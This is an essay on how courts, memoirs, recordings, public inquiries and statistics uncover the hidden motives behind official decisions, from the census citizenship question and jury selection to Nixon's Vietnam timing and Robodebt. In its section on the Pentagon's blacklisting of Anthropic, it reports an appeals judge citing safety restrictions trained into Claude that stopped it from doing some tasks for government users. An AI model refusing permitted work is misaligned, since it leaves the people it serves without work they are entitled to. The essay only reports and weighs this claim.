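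In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the voting-rights explanation was contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the rule that agencies must give genuine reasons, rather than on discrimination law, but much of his evidence concerned the sequence of events and departures from normal procedure. He also held that Ross could reasonably have added the question on the evidence before him, so his decision failed only because the stated reason was false. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation, and warned that opponents of other policies would now make the same accusation.

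The ruling did not identify Ross's real reason. Furman had also found that the stated reason was a pretext, but could not determine the real one. He had no testimony from Ross because the Supreme Court had blocked the deposition. Other evidence points towards a political reason. Kris Kobach, a Republican state official, had written to Ross about the effect of counting noncitizens on seats in Congress. After the Republican redistricting strategist Thomas Hofeller died, his daughter found files that included a 2015 study. It concluded that citizenship data could help Republicans and non-Hispanic white people when states redrew their districts. Neither document shows what Ross was thinking.

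The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, which was free to try again with an honest reason. But the census forms had to go to the printer, and President Trump gave up on adding the question two weeks later. With more time, the government might have offered a better explanation and added the question.

### Jury selection and the neutral reason

Courts have much more experience testing motives in jury selection, mostly with discouraging results. American lawyers can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. In Batson v. Kentucky (1986), the Supreme Court made an exception for suspected racial discrimination. If the other side points to signs of it, the lawyer must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. In 1995, in a case where the prosecutor had cited a juror's long hair and beard, the Court added that a reason need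 not be persuasive, or even plausible, to count as race-neutral.

Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien studied 173 capital cases in North Carolina under this rule and found that prosecutors removed about 53% of eligible Black jurors but 26% of the others. In 2016, Daniel Pollitt and Brittany Warren reviewed 114 decisions by the state's appeal courts, but found none in which the court had ruled that a prosecutor's stated reason for removing a minority juror was a cover for discrimination. The state's supreme court first made such a ruling in 2022.

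An experiment by Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton (2007) shows why the test so often fails. They asked 199 people, including 81 law students and 28 practising lawyers, to act as the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant and remove one of two potential jurors, either a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an advertising executive who was sceptical of statistics. Sommers and Norton varied which man was Black and which was white. Participants removed the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white. They rarely mentioned race when explaining their choice, and instead stressed whichever weakness the Black juror had.

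These figures also show a problem that better judges could not solve. If being Black never protected the journalist from removal, then of every 77 participants who removed him when he was Black, 53 would have removed him anyway, and race was decisive for the other 24, or about 31%. A judge who sees only one of those removals, and who can find discrimination only if it is more likely than not, should rule that it was not proved, even knowing that nearly a third of such removals depended on race.

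Judges are better able to test a stated reason when they have more evidence. In Flowers v. Mississippi (2019), the Supreme Court ruled against a prosecutor who had removed 41 of 42 potential Black jurors over six trials of the same man. At the sixth trial, he put a total of 145 questions to the five Black jurors he removed and 12 questions to the 11 white jurors he kept. In Foster v. Chatman (2016), the defence had the prosecutors' own notes, which highlighted Black jurors' names in green. But it got them only through a public-records request, and the Court's ruling came nearly 30 years after the trial.

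Some states have stopped relying on proof of motive. Since 2018, judges in Washington State have had to disallow the removal of a juror if an objective observer could view race as a factor, and they presume that some common explanations, such as the juror's distrust of the police, are invalid. Arizona abolished removals without cause in 2022. These rules prevent some harmless removals, but judges no longer have to decide whether each lawyer is lying.

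### A president's motives

The Supreme Court has gone furthest in protecting presidents from questions about their motives. In Trump v. United States (2024), it held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons, at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. Judges may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that otherwise courts could examine even an obviously official act whenever someone alleged an improper purpose.

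The majority also restricted the evidence prosecutors can use. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with most of the ruling, objected that this would make it harder to prosecute a president for taking a bribe. Roberts replied that prosecutors could still use the public record of the official act and evidence of what the president had demanded or received. But they could not probe the act itself using testimony or private records of the president or his advisers, which are the sources most likely to reveal a motive.

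The ruling is about criminal prosecution, so people can still sue the agencies that carry out a president's orders. In those suits, judges may still defer heavily to the government on security. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, despite his hostile statements about Muslims, because the policy was plausibly related to its stated security purpose.

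### Self-dealing in companies

Company law begins with a similar presumption. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, judges normally assume that directors acted in good faith and do not second-guess their decisions. But directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own. If most of the board, or a controlling shareholder, stands to gain personally from a deal, the presumption usually no longer applies, and the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. The challenger has to show that the directors or shareholder had a personal interest, but not that it was decisive.

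Discovery can reveal the motive as well. In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that Rick Stollmeyer, chief executive of the software company Mindbody, had steered its sale towards the private-equity firm Vista, partly because he wanted to sell his own shares quickly for cash. His private messages were important evidence. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the finding against him in 2024, but cleared Vista of helping him.

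To get discovery, however, shareholders must describe the wrongdoing in enough detail to keep a judge from dismissing the case. Delaware therefore lets them inspect company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected self-dealing, and a credible basis for the suspicion. Before 2025, judges could order companies to hand over emails if the formal records were not enough.

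Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now generally get only a fixed list of formal documents, including minutes, materials given to the board and directors' independence questionnaires. A judge can order more if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that specific records are essential. If a company has no minutes, the judge can order it to provide the nearest equivalent.

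Supporters wanted to spare companies expensive searches based on weak suspicions, and worried that more companies would leave Delaware, as Tesla had. The change gives companies a reason to keep minutes. But self-interested reasons rarely appear in minutes, so shareholders have lost early access to the records most likely to reveal a motive. They can still get emails through discovery if the case gets that far.

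The same law made it easier to protect conflicted deals from challenge. For most deals with a controlling shareholder, approval by either an independent committee or a majority of the disinterested shareholders is now enough. Courts previously required both for full protection. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld these provisions in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy in early 2026. Judges will therefore rely more on these independent approvals.

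The duty of loyalty is a poor fit for many decisions about releasing AI models. It protects the company, so an executive who releases a model too early to make money for all the shareholders, including themselves, may not have been disloyal at all. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of the public. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance those interests, and owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. (Musk's suit against OpenAI relied on other legal claims.)

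### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two federal courts reached different conclusions in 2026 about why the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. The Pentagon had used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

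On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, or perhaps invoke emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, and it challenged the designations in separate courts.

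On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). She used the same kind of test as in the Ohio teacher's case. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor, and the government then had to show that it would have, not just could have, acted the same way without that speech.

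Lin had unusually candid statements to work with. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only risk analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon also departed from its own regulations, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Amodei.

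The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government came to argue instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin cited the census case and concluded that the stated reasons appeared pretextual.

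The evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage is strong. It is harder to show that Anthropic's criticism was the real reason, because the company rejected the contract terms and criticised them publicly in the same week. Lin gave weight to the timing of the punishment, which came a day after Amodei's statement. But Hegseth had already set his deadline for the day of the punishment, so the timing would have been the same if he cared only about the refusal. Michael's email also fits a third explanation, that the designation was a bargaining tactic.

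The memo's complaints about the press are better evidence of retaliation, as is the breadth of the ban. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon would drop a supplier, but not why it would forbid contractors to do unrelated business with that supplier. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that Anthropic had worked under similar restrictions for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern.

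Lin distinguished her case from an earlier 2026 case in which the appeals court above hers had rejected a federal workers' union's retaliation claim. In that case, the hostile remarks were in talking points that accompanied the president's order, not in the order itself. Officials who keep hostility out of formal documents therefore have a better chance of winning, whatever their motives.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to restrictions trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users,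 and to a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Lin had given similar incidents little weight. The refusals she discussed involved a commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

The two courts differed partly because they applied different statutes. The one in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington majority held that a supplier could meet the second definition without a bad motive and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had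 not written the law for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

However, that difference concerns Anthropic's motives, and the courts also disagreed about the government's. This may be partly because the cases differed in scope. The Washington judges reviewed an exclusion from Pentagon work, which the refused contract term can plausibly explain. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the refused term explains much less well. But the same officials made both designations on the same day, so the two findings about retaliation are still hard to reconcile.

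Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

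## What memoirs, tapes and public inquiries have revealed

The Supreme Court's 2024 limits on evidence of a president's motives bind prosecutors but not historians. Advisers write memoirs, archives release diaries and tapes, and governments sometimes set up public inquiries into decisions that went badly. These sources have revealed political reasons that the official account omitted, though often decades later and from people with their own interests.

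### Gates on Clinton, Bolton on Trump

In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the surge, which would send more than 20,000 extra troops to Iraq. Hillary Clinton, then a senator seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, opposed it as an escalation of a failing policy. By 2009 she was secretary of state and Robert Gates was defence secretary. Gates wrote in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that, at a White House meeting about a similar increase in Afghanistan, Clinton told President Obama her opposition to the surge had been political because she was running against him in Iowa. Gates added that Obama "conceded vaguely" that opposition to the surge had been political.

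Gates's evidence is better than most recollections because, according to the Washington Examiner, his accounts of meetings drew partly on notes that he and his aides made at the time. But he paraphrased both politicians, as The Hill's *Hillary Clinton opposed Iraq surge for political reasons, Gates says in memoir* pointed out, and his book is the only public record of the exchange. Obama's aides disputed the part about him, noting that he had always opposed the Iraq war. Parry (2014) wrote in an opinion article critical of Clinton that her team had not challenged Gates.

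Gates had a book to sell, and The National Interest's *How Washington Broke Robert Gates* described him as a lifelong Republican who seemed more comfortable with Bush than with Obama. KPBS's *Gates Memoir Could Prove Helpful To Hillary Clinton In 2016* (2014) reported that many Republicans seized on his damaging story about Clinton. But his memoir also praised her highly, and Sivolella (2014) suspected that he wanted kind treatment in her forthcoming memoir or a way back into government. If Gates was trying to please Clinton, he had little reason to invent a story that damaged her.

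Clinton also had a reason to say what Gates reports. She was arguing for more troops in Afghanistan, and she could answer the obvious objection, that she had opposed the Iraq surge, by saying her opposition had been political. Even if she meant it, the remark shows only that she was thinking about the Iowa contest. Almost every Democratic senator opposed the surge, including many who were not running for office, so she might well have opposed it without Obama in the race.

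John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, made a much broader charge in *The Room Where It Happened* (2020). He wrote that he could hardly identify a significant decision during his tenure "that wasn't driven by re-election calculations", Good Morning America reported. His best-known example is from a summit in Osaka in June 2019. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reelection help from China* (2020), Bolton wrote that Trump "pleaded" with China's president, Xi Jinping, for help with his re-election. By Bolton's account, Trump wanted China to buy produce from American farmers, an important group of voters for him, as WHYY's *Bolton* explained.

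Trump called Bolton a liar. Robert Lighthizer, his trade representative, had been at the meeting and told a Senate hearing that Trump never made the request, according to WGBH's *Bolton says Trump asked China to help him get reelected* (2020). Lighthizer also said he had no recollection of it, which is a weaker claim, and he still worked for Trump. The government's review of the manuscript made the dispute harder to settle, because reviewers asked Bolton to remove the quotation marks from nearly every conversation with a foreign leader. Readers therefore cannot tell which words he remembered as Trump's own.

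Bolton had clear interests in the matter. Trump had pushed him out the previous September, and the two had disagreed over Iran and North Korea. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) noted that he had also resisted calls to testify in the House's impeachment inquiry without a subpoena. The public therefore got his account from a book he was selling rather than from sworn testimony.

Independent evidence supports the Ukraine part of Bolton's charge. The White House's memo of Trump's July 2019 call with Ukraine's president records Trump asking for an investigation of Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. Evangelista, Goldgeier and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of White House Presidential Tapes in Scholarship*, treat this memo as a rare exception, because such documents seldom mention domestic politics. The memo does not cover his other examples. In an interview transcribed in Audacy's *Pirated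 editions of John Bolton memoir have appeared online*, Bolton said that politics plays a role in every aspect of executive decision-making. If so, he needed to show that it was decisive in Trump's case. An adviser whose advice a president keeps rejecting may also find it easier to blame the election than to question his own advice.

Both authors described other people's political motives and cast themselves as dismayed. Outside the Beltway's *Robert Gates Hits Obama, Biden, Clinton In New Book* quotes Gates as writing that he had tried to be fair about the "actions and motivations of others". Bush did much the same in *Decision Points* (2010). He recalls that in 2006 Mitch McConnell, a Republican leader in the Senate, asked him to bring some troops home from Iraq because Bush's unpopularity threatened the party's majority, and that he refused. An author knows more about his own reasons than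 about anyone else's, but has the least incentive to publish them. Some people with a story to tell never write a memoir, for instance because they have signed a non-disparagement agreement of the kind some AI companies have used.

### The missile trade that Kennedy's aides hid

In October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove nuclear missiles from Cuba. Officially, he got only a vague American promise not to invade the island. But the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) recounts that President Kennedy had secretly sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

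Khrushchev tried to confirm the secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey in a private letter. Robert Kennedy returned it, telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that he feared it might one day come out and do "irreparable harm to my political career", according to Dobrynin's cable held by the University of Maryland Digital Archive. People who keep something out of a record rarely explain why, and Kennedy's explanation survived only because Dobrynin reported it to Moscow.

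President Kennedy told three of his predecessors that he had not traded bases to end the Cuban missile crisis. He also helped a friend with a magazine article on the crisis and pencilled in a line accusing Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich", meaning a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938. The line referred to Stevenson's proposal to trade bases, which Kennedy had then done.

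Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, after his assassination. In the published version, he tells the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there can be no quid pro quo, but that he expects the missiles in Turkey to be gone soon after the crisis. In his diary, he was explicit that the missiles were part of the deal. Theodore Sorensen, a former White House aide who edited the book, admitted at a Moscow conference in 1989 that he had cut those references because the trade was still secret.

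By then the secret was becoming public. In 1980 the historian Barton Bernstein had used newly declassified papers to show that the President privately made a hedged promise about the Jupiters (Bernstein, *Cuban Missile Crisis*). The Kennedy Library began releasing transcripts of the White House tapes in 1987, and McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, acknowledged the deal in a 1988 book.

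The secrecy had a respectable purpose too. Turkey belonged to NATO, and an open trade would have suggested to other members that Washington might bargain away their defences under threat. Congressional elections were also nine days off when Khrushchev gave way. Concern for the alliance alone could explain hiding the trade in 1962, but it is less convincing as the whole reason for keeping it hidden long after the missiles had left Turkey in 1963. Robert Kennedy's remark is the best evidence of a personal motive because it concerned this letter, though he may have picked a reason that a Soviet diplomat would believe.

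The tapes also contain evidence about why the President acted at all. On the first day of the crisis he thought the missiles in Cuba changed little militarily, since the Soviets could already destroy the United States. But he had publicly warned them in September against placing offensive weapons there. "Last month, I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. After he left the room, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the missiles "a domestic political problem". Two days later McNamara repeated that the problem was not military, but the CIA director's memo of that meeting omits the remark.

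James Goldgeier and Elizabeth Saunders, in the forum introduced by Evangelista, take these exchanges as evidence that domestic politics can drive even nuclear decisions. Evangelista cautions that "political" can mean more than electoral. McNamara's list of problems included holding the alliance together, influencing Khrushchev's next moves and dealing with the American public. Only the last might have been about votes, and even a president who never faced another election would want public support in a nuclear crisis.

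Historians can also check the minutes against the surviving tapes. On one tape Kennedy is annoyed that nobody has approached Turkey about the Jupiter missiles, which he says he has been talking about for a week. The note-taker, Bromley Smith, wrote that the President "recalled that he had asked that consideration be given" to withdrawing them. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, a transcript of two and a half hours runs to about 87 pages, while the minutes of some later meetings run to six or seven at most. Smith had to leave out most of the conversation, but he also made the President sound much less interested in the trade that ended the crisis.

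The tapes can also mislead. Kennedy chose when to switch the machine on, and most of the others in the room did not know about it. The columnist William Safire, who had written speeches for President Nixon, accused the Kennedy brothers of performing for history while their colleagues thought aloud. That may be true of some passages, but Kennedy's recorded interest in a trade contradicted the tough public image he was cultivating, so he was not performing for voters at the time. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library, also found numerous mistakes in the first published transcripts, including words attributed to the wrong speaker.

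*Thirteen Days* also flattered its author. Robert Kennedy presented himself as proposing that his brother answer Khrushchev's first, milder letter and ignore the second. According to the History News Network, some participants and scholars credit the idea to other advisers, such as former ambassador Llewellyn Thompson. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007), an essay based on the transcripts and other documents of the time, concludes that more people deserve credit for the outcome than his reputation suggests.

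### Nixon, Kissinger and the 1972 election

From February 1971, Nixon's voice-activated system recorded conversations without anyone selecting them. By July 1973 it had recorded more than 3,700 hours, including discussions of how to leave Vietnam. In public, Nixon had said the pace of withdrawal depended on South Vietnam's ability to defend itself, progress in the peace talks and the level of enemy activity.

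On 15 December 1970, before the taping began, Nixon's chief of staff, Haldeman (1970), recorded in the *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, opposed pulling out of Vietnam in 1971 because the bad effects might appear before the 1972 election. Kissinger preferred a final pullout in the autumn of 1972, when any bad results would come "too late to affect the election". Haldeman thought this made sense. Six days later, Kissinger made a similar case to Nixon, who "seemed to agree in general" but wanted to see plans (*H. R. “Bob” Haldeman on 21 December 1970*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, 2014).

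The most quoted tape is from 3 August 1972, three months before the election. In the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition transcript, *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 3 August 1972*, Nixon says that South Vietnam probably cannot survive anyway and that winning the election is "terribly important". He then asks whether the United States could still have a viable foreign policy if North Vietnam took over a year or two later. Kissinger answers that it could, if the collapse looked like the result of South Vietnamese incompetence. He says they need a formula that will hold things together for a year or two.

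Historians call this strategy a "decent interval", and *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 3* (2014) reports that many of them believe Nixon and Kissinger pursued it. Ken Hughes, who transcribed the August tape, called it a "taped confession" in CBS News' *Election Role In Vietnam Pullout?*. Writing for the History News Network, he accused Nixon of sacrificing 20,000 American lives to put off a collapse until a decent interval after the election. Jeffrey Kimball, another historian, made the narrower claim that the election played a part in the timing. Larry Berman thought the tape confirmed that Kissinger favoured a decent interval, but believed Nixon was much more doubtful.

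*H-Diplo Roundtable XXVI-9* (Asselin, Basha i Novosejt and colleagues, 2024) discusses a book by David Prentice. Prentice objects that scholars have treated Nixon's private musings as proof of his intentions, when anyone might voice doubts while events are changing quickly. Aurélie Basha i Novosejt is not persuaded that the administration believed South Vietnam could last. She quotes an October 1972 tape in which Nixon says of the South Vietnamese that "maybe they just have to be collapsed".

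Seeking a decent interval and delaying the withdrawal for the election are separate charges. A president who was not running again might still want a gap between the American departure and a defeat, to protect the country's reputation. The August tape is mainly evidence for the first charge. Most American troops had already gone home by then, so nothing said that day could have set the pace of their withdrawal. Haldeman's diary is better evidence for the second because it was private, discusses dates, and records Kissinger tying his preferred date directly to the election. Kissinger also warned that trouble the administration would be unable to deal with might mount during 1972, which could be a military reason for that date.

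Kissinger's replies are not strong. In an Associated Press interview carried by CBS News, he said people were making too much of one informal conversation, and pointed to letters in which Nixon instructed him not to be affected by the election. But Nixon thought carefully about what his records would prove. In another August 1972 conversation in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, he stressed the need for a record that would let him blame his Democratic opponent if the talks failed. In 1964, President Johnson had similarly told his secretary of state to compliment and agree with Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon and a possible Republican opponent, because "we got to build that record". Nixon's letters to Kissinger could be sincere, or he could have written them to build a similar record.

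In *White House Years*, excerpted in Time, Kissinger also dismissed the idea that the settlement was a fraud to help Nixon win, arguing that the polls showed Nixon didn't need help. That is a fair point about October 1972, but when Kissinger proposed his timetable in December 1970, nobody could have known that Nixon would win easily.

It is much harder to say what Nixon would have done without an election. Prentice writes that both Nixon and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, put re-election ahead of a slower, costlier withdrawal. Voters' impatience therefore pushed Nixon to bring troops home sooner, while fear of a visible collapse pushed him to put off the end. Hughes's figure of 20,000 covers nearly all the Americans who died in Vietnam during Nixon's presidency, but the election can account for all those deaths only if Nixon would otherwise have left almost at once. The diary and tapes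 make it likely that the election influenced the final date, but they can't show how many people died as a result.

### Looking for election pressure across wars

The political scientist Andrew Payne has searched for electoral influence more systematically, in a 2020 article on the Iraq war and in *War on the Ballot* (2023), which also covers Korea and Vietnam. He uses declassified documents and interviews with former officials and commanders to trace how the options changed as an election approached. In the article, he examines whether presidents delay decisions that carry electoral risk, and whether they weaken or drop options that look better on military grounds.

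Payne counts an election as influencing a decision only if it changed the decision's timing or content. Someone mentioning votes in a meeting is not enough. This comes close to a test of decisive influence, and it requires judging what the president would have done with no election coming. Advice from generals and civilian officials gives a starting point, but these advisers disagree with one another and have their own interests. Interviews can fill gaps in the written record, but they rely on people's memories of why they acted.

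On 1 November 2006, George W. Bush told reporters that Donald Rumsfeld would stay as defence secretary. A week later, the day after Republicans lost control of Congress, Bush announced Rumsfeld's departure. He admitted that he had not wanted to bring up such a decision in the last days of the campaign, and said he was keeping the war out of politics. Some Republicans complained that an earlier dismissal would have saved them seats. The election clearly affected when Bush made the announcement, but the delay may have hurt his party, so it is hard to be confident that his motive was self-interested.

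Responding to electoral pressure can also be legitimate. Voters control a war through elections, and a president who ends one because the public has turned against it is arguably doing the job. This does not justify Kissinger's advice in 1970, because he wanted the consequences of withdrawal to appear after people had voted, which would have denied them the information they needed to judge the decision.

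Payne's cases can show how election pressure sometimes changes military decisions, but not how often, because Korea, Vietnam and Iraq were long, unpopular wars in which presidents had unusually strong reasons to worry about voters.

### Why public inquiries usually stop at process

A public inquiry can combine most of the sources described so far, using documents and witnesses a few years after the events. Britain held several on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the government had justified by Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons. In February 2004, after searchers had failed to find the weapons, Tony Blair's government asked Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to review the intelligence. Butler chose to focus on structures, systems and processes rather than individuals' actions. The Conservative opposition withdrew its support because it thought this focus too narrow.

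In his report that July, Butler found that Blair and a small group of ministers and officials had often discussed Iraq informally, and that the cabinet heard frequent oral briefings but did not discuss good papers written by officials. He worried that this reduced the scope for "informed collective political judgement". The government's published dossier had left out warnings about how thin some of the intelligence was, but Butler found no evidence of deliberate distortion.

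Reviewers had few written records of these informal talks, as with the Fed's pre-meetings. The talks also excluded colleagues who might have asked awkward questions or later testified about the answers. Butler could prove from diaries and missing papers that the talks were informal, but he could not recover what people had said.

The larger Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot began in 2009 and reported in July 2016, after hearing more than 150 witnesses. Chilcot concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options, and that Blair had presented the threat with a certainty the intelligence did not justify. The inquiry's most revealing document was a private note that Blair sent to President Bush in July 2002, eight months before the invasion. It began, "I will be with you, whatever." Neither the foreign secretary nor the defence secretary saw the note before Blair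 sent it.

The note suggests that Blair was much more firmly committed to the American alliance than he had told the public. It does not show that his reasons were self-interested, since a prime minister can sincerely think the alliance vital to the country, and the rest of the note set out conditions for success. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. Blair responded that the report should end accusations of bad faith. In a 2017 interview, Chilcot said he did not think Blair had been "straight with the nation", though he also thought Blair had believed his own case. That judgement concerns Blair's candour and does not explain why he was so eager to persuade people.

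Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated an automated debt-recovery program that began in 2015. The program estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings, and demanded repayment when the estimate suggested they had been overpaid. The government unlawfully raised about A$1.7 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people. Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation, yet the proposal ministers approved said no legislation was necessary.

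In her July 2023 report, Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. In Holmes's view, Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, had stayed silent knowing that Morrison wanted the proposal and that it could not deliver the promised savings without averaging. Holmes also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had released information about the scheme's critics to distract from its problems and discourage criticism, and she called the release an abuse of power. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

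Holmes could compel witnesses and documents, which Chilcot could not. She also had legal advice that contradicted what ministers were told, so she could ask particular people why they had not spoken up. The Rogers Commission similarly had witnesses to Thiokol's reversal of its advice when it wrote that the company had done so to accommodate a customer. Even so, Holmes's finding about Campbell concerns what Campbell knew, and only suggests why she kept quiet. Pleasing a minister may help an official's career, but some officials think it is their duty.

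Inquiries have practical reasons to avoid making findings about motive. Missing meeting minutes or a skipped legal check are easy to prove and lead to a clear recommendation, but an inquiry cannot recommend that ministers have better motives. British inquiries give people a chance to answer criticism before publication, and findings of bad motive are the most likely to be challenged. Statutory inquiries in Britain may not rule on civil or criminal liability, so their chairs are wary of language that sounds like a verdict. Some evidence may also be missing, as it was for the Covid-19 Inquiry when politicians' messages disappeared.

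The government that sets up an inquiry also chooses its chair and terms, and has interests of its own. Blair's government commissioned the Butler review of a war that Blair had led the country into. Australia's Labor government created the Robodebt commission within months of defeating the coalition that had run the scheme. Butler's narrow remit made a finding about motive unlikely, while Labor stood to gain from harsh findings about its opponents. These facts help explain why the Robodebt commission asked about individuals and the Butler review mostly did not, though they don't show that either chair, Butler or Holmes, was biased.

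### Why the revealed cases give no detection rate

Cases like these became well known because evidence of the motive surfaced, so they don't show that hidden motives usually come out. If ten have come to light, there may have been twelve in all or a thousand, and the ten would look the same either way. Their number is also weak evidence of how often decision-makers act from self-interest.

The delays between decisions and the exposure of their motives are also misleading. A motive behind a 2019 decision can appear in a list today only if it came out within a few years, so recent cases seem to emerge quickly because the slower ones are still missing. Tapes will not help with those, because no president since Nixon is known to have recorded his conversations so comprehensively. The evidence also tends to come from rivals, former colleagues and political opponents, so a motive that a whole group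 shared and wanted to hide is less likely to appear than one that somebody resented.

A better estimate would start from decisions that were not selected because of a scandal. Trachtenberg suggests comparing the White House tapes with the minutes of the same meetings to see whether the differences follow a pattern. Nixon's tapes would suit this best because his system recorded automatically. Researchers could take a random sample of meetings, mark every mention of votes or elections, and count how many appear in the minutes. This would measure how often minutes omit political reasons that someone said aloud, but it would miss unspoken reasons and would not show which reasons were decisive.

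| Decision | Reason given at the time | Later source | What it showed | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the Cuban missile crisis (1962) | Soviet withdrawal in return for a promise not to invade | Tapes, Bundy's and Sorensen's admissions, Dobrynin's cables | A secret missile trade, which Robert Kennedy kept off paper partly to protect his career | 25–27 for the trade, about 30 for the career remark |
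| Timing of the withdrawal from Vietnam (1970–72) | South Vietnam's readiness, the peace talks, enemy activity | Haldeman's diary, published in 1994, and the August 1972 tape | Kissinger urged a date too late to affect the election; historians dispute how far Nixon followed him | About 23 for the diary, 31 for the tape |
| Clinton's opposition to the Iraq surge (2007) | Escalation of a failing policy | Gates's memoir | An alleged admission that the Iowa contest was the reason | 7 |
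| Rumsfeld's removal (2006) | Bush said that Rumsfeld would stay | Bush's own statement | Bush held back the news until after the election | 0 (one week) |
| Trump's request to Xi (2019) | Trade policy | Bolton's memoir | An alleged plea for help with re-election, which Lighthizer denied | 1 |
| Britain's part in invading Iraq (2003) | Iraq's weapons | Butler and Chilcot reports | Informal decisions and overstated certainty, with no finding of a self-interested reason | 1 and 13 |
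| Robodebt (2015) | Lawful recovery of overpayments | Royal Commission | An official kept quiet about a legal problem, knowing that the minister wanted the scheme | 8 |

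## Statistical patterns and software as ways of finding motives

For some kinds of decision, researchers can examine thousands of cases, including those that never caused a scandal. If the decisions are similar enough, patterns in their timing or in who benefits can reveal an interest that isn't recorded in any single file. The best example comes from executive pay.

### Stock options with suspiciously lucky dates

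A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. The lower that price, the more the option is worth. Some companies therefore picked a recent day when the share price had been low and recorded it as the grant date. This practice, called backdating, gave executives extra pay while the company reported an ordinary grant at the market price, which accounting rules at the time did not treat as an expense.

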